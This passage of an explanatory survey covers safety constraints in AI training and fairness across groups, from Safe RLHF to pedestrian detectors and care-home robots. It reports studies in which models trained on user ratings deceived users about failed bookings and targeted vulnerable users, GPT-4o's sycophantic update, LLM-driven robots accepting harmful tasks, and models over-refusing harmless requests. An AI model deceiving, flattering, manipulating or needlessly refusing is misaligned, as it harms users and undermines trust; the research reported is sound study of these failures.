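A single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, since the most complete answer to a would-be murderer is both the most helpful and the most harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked raters to compare answers separately on each. The raters also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. They then used Lagrangian training to raise the reward while limiting the average cost.

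After three rounds, raters judged 2.45% of answers harmful, down from 53.08%, and found the answers more helpful. Seven fixed weightings of reward against cost gave worse results. This is strong evidence that separating the two judgements helps, at least for the researchers' own test prompts and for single questions rather than longer conversations.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the harmfulness of every answer, but they limited the average instead because it is easier to train on. Many harmless answers can therefore offset a very harmful one, as with the care-home robot's shifts.

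*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of costs, or harm scores, instead. If the old and new models' answers are each sorted from least to most harmful, then ideally each answer in the new list is no more harmful than its counterpart in the old one. Training rewards the sum of the improvements and can give extra weight to the most harmful answers. The theorem guarantees the full reduction in risk only if every answer meets this ideal, which the training constraint alone does not ensure.

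The new method improved modestly on Safe RLHF. With all the weight on the worst answers, 97% of the new model's answers were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before either method. However, the cost model that judged these answers had also guided the training. When a different language model judged answers to unfamiliar harmful prompts, the new method won 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 25% and tied the rest.

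Other researchers have extended Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues added the safety test described in an earlier section. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) covers models that also take images, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model produces an answer, without changing the model itself.

All these methods inherit the cost model's mistakes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a user whose book includes a jailbreak scene. Safe RLHF's cost model classified a harmless answer as unsafe, with a score of 0.80, while the paper's own model gave it 0.05. Such mistakes happen partly because comparing two harmless answers still makes one look worse. The raters' judgements are also inconsistent. In Dai and colleagues' study, raters agreed with each other about 67% of the time on safety and about 62% of the time on a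 single overall preference.

### When users' reactions are the reward

Raters cost money, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on such ratings from simulated users. It had already had safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

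- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When a booking tool failed, which users couldn't see, it told them that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

In these experiments, all users gave ratings that rewarded harm. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only a few of whom were vulnerable. Their descriptions suggested, for example, that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when vulnerable users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

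Here injury and unequal treatment have the same cause. Nobody told the model to treat vulnerable people differently, but doing so earned the most approval. If it harmed every vulnerable user and nobody else, its overall rate of harm would be 2%, slightly below the 2.45% that remained after Safe RLHF, so a limit on the average could miss the problem. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users) also missed it, as the model scored the same as before training.

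Safety measures helped less than the researchers expected. Harmful behaviour hardly declined even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

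Language models played the users, so the 2% figure does not estimate how many real people are vulnerable. The experiments show what training can do if such people exist. Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about who will rate it.

### An update that users liked

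Real users saw a milder version of this problem in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings may therefore be only part of the explanation.

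OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had liked it. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers had noticed a problem that the company had no way to measure. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process so that it would not have to rely on a tester's unease the next time. Saunders and colleagues similarly used a few hours of human decisions to train a Blocker. People are most useful for discovering and describing a harm, which a program is then better at checking for millions of times.

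### Whose judgement?

Checking everything by hand would be impractical. If a service produces a million answers a day and a person needs 30 seconds for each, checking them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. This would cost roughly $58,000 to $76,000 a day at the wages of Dai and colleagues' raters, about $7 to $9 an hour. Developers therefore have people check a sample, which may contain no examples of a rare harm.

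People also disagree about what is harmful, and some are careless or dishonest. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* warns that safety methods often neglect wrong signals from people, and that a robot may have to balance the values of several people or cope with someone who deliberately misleads it. If most raters see nothing wrong with a condescending answer to a disabled person, the cost model will learn to score it as harmless. Outsiders can find flaws in a written rule, as Meta's auditors did when they objected to counting impressions instead of people, but a prejudice spread across thousands of ratings is much harder to find.

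## Do safety guarantees protect every group equally?

Prejudiced ratings can make a safety system neglect a group, but even a correct guarantee can leave a group badly protected if it limits only the harm to everyone taken together. Suppose 5% of the care home's residents face a 1% chance of a collision each time they meet the robot, and the others face a 0.05% chance. If all residents meet the robot equally often, the overall rate is

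$$0.05 \times 1\% + 0.95 \times 0.05\% = 0.0975\%.$$

The robot meets a limit of 0.1%, although the smaller group bears twenty times the risk and suffers just over half of all collisions.

Tests can also miss a difference in risk between groups. By the $3/n$ rule, 3,000 test encounters without a collision show with 95% confidence that the overall collision rate is below about 0.1%. But if only 150 of those encounters involve the smaller group, the upper limit for that group is 2%. Even if the group's true risk were 1% per encounter, there would be a 22% chance of seeing no collisions in 150 encounters.

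### Whom the detectors miss

A safety filter can protect only the people its sensors detect. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The table shows three of them.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
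| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |

Cascade RCNN performed far better than CSP for both groups, but the relative gap between them was larger. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, so the overall miss rate barely reflects how often children were missed. If Cascade RCNN had missed every child, its overall miss rate would have risen only from about 6% to 8%. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that all 24 leading methods on another benchmark missed children more often than adults.

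The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, scored object detectors on average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false alarms. When a detector's box had to overlap closely with the hand-drawn box, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. With a looser requirement, the scores were almost equal, at 92.0% and 91.4%. The test images showed only 100 darker-skinned people, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000.

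Li and colleagues used the looser requirement and found no significant difference on average. But all four of their general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, three of them by a statistically significant margin. *FACET* (2023) reports the lowest detection rate for people with the darkest perceived skin, however strict the overlap requirement. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found no significant bias by skin tone, gender or ethnicity in the detector YOLO11.

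These results suggest that a skin-tone gap in detection depends on the detector and on how precisely it has to locate a person. Precision matters for a safety filter because its proof holds only if the error in a person's position stays within a stated limit. If the real error is larger for one group, the proof fails more often for that group.

Average results can also hide differences between situations. In Li and colleagues' study, detectors missed about 17% of both men and women by day, but 33% of men and 37% of women at night. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians. The detectors were more likely to miss people who stood with their legs together or appeared from the side, and hidden lower bodies caused more misses than hidden heads or shoulders. Detectors may therefore miss more people in care homes, where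 walking frames and wheelchairs often hide people's legs, although the study did not test wheelchair users separately.

### Whose bodies the assumptions fit

Even when the robot detects everyone, its safety proof may assume a top speed that some people exceed. Thumm and Althoff's proof for a robot arm covers body movements up to 2 metres per second. A body in free fall passes that speed after about 20 centimetres, so the proof is most likely to fail for people who fall often. Some mobility scooters travel at 3 metres per second. A robot moving at 1 metre per second needs about 2.6 metres of free space in front of such a scooter and 1.9 metres in front of a person moving at 2 metres per second, according to the stopping formula from the section on robots.

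Many robots use a neural network to predict where people will walk, and researchers usually judge these networks by their average error, which can hide large individual errors. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026), one network's predictions of people's final positions were off by 0.55 metres on average, but 7,521 of them were off by more than a metre. Giving large errors more weight in training reduced the average to 0.50 metres and the number of errors over a metre to 6,033.

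People who move unusually may account for a disproportionate share of such errors, because training data mostly show other people. *Sparse Pedestrian Character Learning for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) provides some evidence that one model does not fit everyone. Information about age or gender improved predictions on one dataset, but gender information made them worse on another.

Limits on contact force also depend on whose bodies researchers measured. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, sets limits for 29 places on the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* traces some of these limits to a study of 100 people. Under the specification, accidental contact must not go beyond the onset of pain. But according to *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, the specification uses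 the third quartile of the volunteers' results as the representative value. By definition, about three quarters of the volunteers would feel pain at that value.

The volunteers in the pain-onset study felt pain at lower values than the specification allows. Very few had even minor bruises at the most pain they could bear. This is reassuring for people like them, but much less so for a resident with fragile skin or brittle bones, who may be injured by a force that only hurts someone else. Researchers have also tested few kinds of contact. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* covered impacts at only two places on the body and notes that most earlier results concern pinching or clamping.

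### Who bears the cost of learning

Exploration can put more risk on one group even if the finished policy treats everyone equally. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) illustrates this with two groups and an option that turns out to be worse for both. For a similar example in a care home, suppose the current meal schedule is worth 6 points to group A and 9 to group B, and a new schedule would be worth 5 to both. Each trial of the new schedule then loses one point for group A or four for group B. If the robot needs 100 trials to learn that the new schedule is worse, the total loss is 100 points when group A does all the exploring and 250 when the groups share it equally. A policy that minimises the total loss therefore leaves all the exploring to group A.

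Some people can benefit from exploration without bearing its risks. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that, under certain conditions, a learner that observes others can keep its own total loss below a fixed amount, however long it continues. Similarly, a care home that installs a policy developed elsewhere benefits from risks borne by the residents of other homes.

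Groups given the same number of trials can still bear unequal burdens. *Signed Exposure* (2026) studies algorithmic attention that can harm the people who receive it. In a simulation in the paper, equal exposure led to a burden ratio of 1.47 between the groups. The algorithm could instead learn to equalise the burden with almost no loss in performance, but its designer had to choose which kind of equality to require.

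Excluding a vulnerable group from exploration causes a different problem, because nobody learns what works for that group. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that too little exploration can be unfair for this reason. If the robot never practises near wheelchair users, the designer has no evidence that it is safe for them. Practice in a simulator reduces the risk, but somebody still has to measure how wheelchair users actually move.

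### Robots controlled by language models

A robot that detects everyone can still make decisions that treat some people worse. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested this with 3,157 written traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added one trait, or a combination such as gender and age, and asked language models whether the car should stop. One small model, Qwen-3, stopped in 92% of scenes that gave no gender, 61% when the pedestrian was female, and 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of those with any other disability label. GPT-4o almost always stopped, with some differences of about half a percentage point.

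These models were small or fairly old, and none was driving a real car. But the results show that stopping for pedestrians in general does not guarantee stopping for each group. Yoldas and colleagues also tried to test GPT-4o with images, but it refused to guess people's traits. That refusal protects people against profiling, but it also meant the method could not measure whether those traits affected the model's decisions.

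In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots from December 2023 to judge tasks for a robot. The number of harmful tasks they called acceptable ranged from one for Microsoft's CoPilot to ten for HuggingChat. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid. Two chatbots rejected "sexual predation" by name but accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

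Newer models still have serious problems. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models with 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. On average, 54.4% of a model's responses violated medical ethics. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. One instruction told the robot to refuse water to a patient who spoke a foreign language. A filter that prevents collisions would not help this patient, because the robot can refuse without touching anyone.

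Other audits show why overall scores are a poor guide to whether groups are protected equally. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), 21 open-weight models often refused harmless requests that mentioned prominent racial or religious groups, yet consistently failed to block attacks on disabled people. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven leading models and found that bias was concentrated in cases where the correct priority was unclear. The direction of the bias also reversed between languages, so averaging results across languages could cancel it out.

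### A limit for every group

The most direct remedy is to give each group its own limit. If $J_{c,i}(\pi)$ is the expected harm to group $i$ under policy $\pi$, training must then satisfy

$$J_{c,i}(\pi) \le d \quad \text{for every group } i.$$

This is the same as limiting the harm to the worst-off group. The robot in the opening example would not meet a limit of 0.1%, because one group's risk is 1%.

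Setting the same upper limit on risk for every group is usually better than requiring equal risk, because the robot could equalise risk by driving less carefully near the safer group. If the designer does not know what limit is achievable, training can instead minimise the risk to whichever group faces the most. But if that group's risk is hard to reduce, the robot may slow down for everyone and reduce it only slightly.

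Setting a separate risk limit for each group requires much more testing. Showing that a group's risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 collision-free encounters with that group. If the group appears in 5% of encounters, the tester needs about 60,000 encounters in total, unless they recruit more people from the group. To be 95% confident about ten groups at once, the tester needs about 5,300 collision-free encounters with each. Including overlapping groups, such as women who use wheelchairs, requires still more encounters.

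Wider safety margins can compensate for weak detection, but they often affect everyone. Suppose a robot's camera takes ten images a second and its detector misses people as often as Cascade RCNN did. If misses in successive images were independent, the chance of missing an adult every time would fall below one in a million after five images, but for a visiting child it would take eleven. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, a person approaches at the same speed, and detection is the only delay, the robot needs 1.75 metres of free space for an adult and 2.95 metres for a child.

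The robot cannot reserve the wider margin for children, because it cannot identify a child it has failed to detect, so it has to apply that margin everywhere. Where it has 1.75 metres of free space, it must slow from 1 to about 0.38 metres per second. The margin would probably have to be even larger, because a detector that misses a child behind a trolley in one image may miss the child in every image.

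If the robot detects someone but can't locate them precisely, it can widen the margin around that person alone. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a similar approach for traffic lights, which can extend the green phase when they detect people with mobility restrictions. For one category of pedestrian, the extension is up to three seconds.

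A better detector would reduce the need for wide margins. When Wilson and colleagues gave darker-skinned pedestrians three times as much weight in training, the strict precision score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned pedestrians. Most of the gap between the groups remained.

### When the limits conflict

Sometimes no policy can satisfy every limit. Suppose the group at higher risk in the care home consists of wheelchair users, who receive 5% of deliveries. A fast delivery takes one minute and a slow one takes two. For wheelchair users, the collision risk is 1% on a fast delivery and 0.1% on a slow one. For other residents, it is 0.05% and 0.01%. The manager sets three limits:

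- No group's average collision risk may exceed 0.1%.
- The groups' average delivery times may differ by at most half a minute.
- The average delivery may take at most 1.2 minutes, or lunch gets cold.

| Policy | Risk, wheelchair users | Risk, others | Time, wheelchair users | Time, others | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1% | 0.05% | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Slow for wheelchair users | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2 min | 1 min | 1.05 min |
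| Also slow for half the others | 0.1% | 0.03% | 2 min | 1.5 min | 1.53 min |
| Always slow | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |

The limit on risk forces every delivery to a wheelchair user to be slow. The limit on unequal service then forces at least half the other deliveries to be slow too, so the average delivery takes at least 1.53 minutes. No amount of training can produce a policy that meets all three limits. A Seldonian algorithm would probably return "no solution found", while the Lagrangian method would keep raising the penalties indefinitely.

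The manager has to decide which limit to relax. Making half the deliveries to wheelchair users fast would make service more equal and satisfy both limits on time, but it would raise their collision risk to 0.55%, more than five times the permitted level. Accepting a one-minute difference in delivery time would protect them better, but it would mean slower service for the people who already waited longest in earlier examples. Slowing more of the other deliveries would avoid both problems, but lunches would arrive cold.

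The manager could also add a second robot to shorten the lunch round, or have staff take over the few deliveries to wheelchair users. If the limit applies to the whole wait and not just the drive, the robot could serve wheelchair users first, which would shorten their wait without making the robot drive faster near them.
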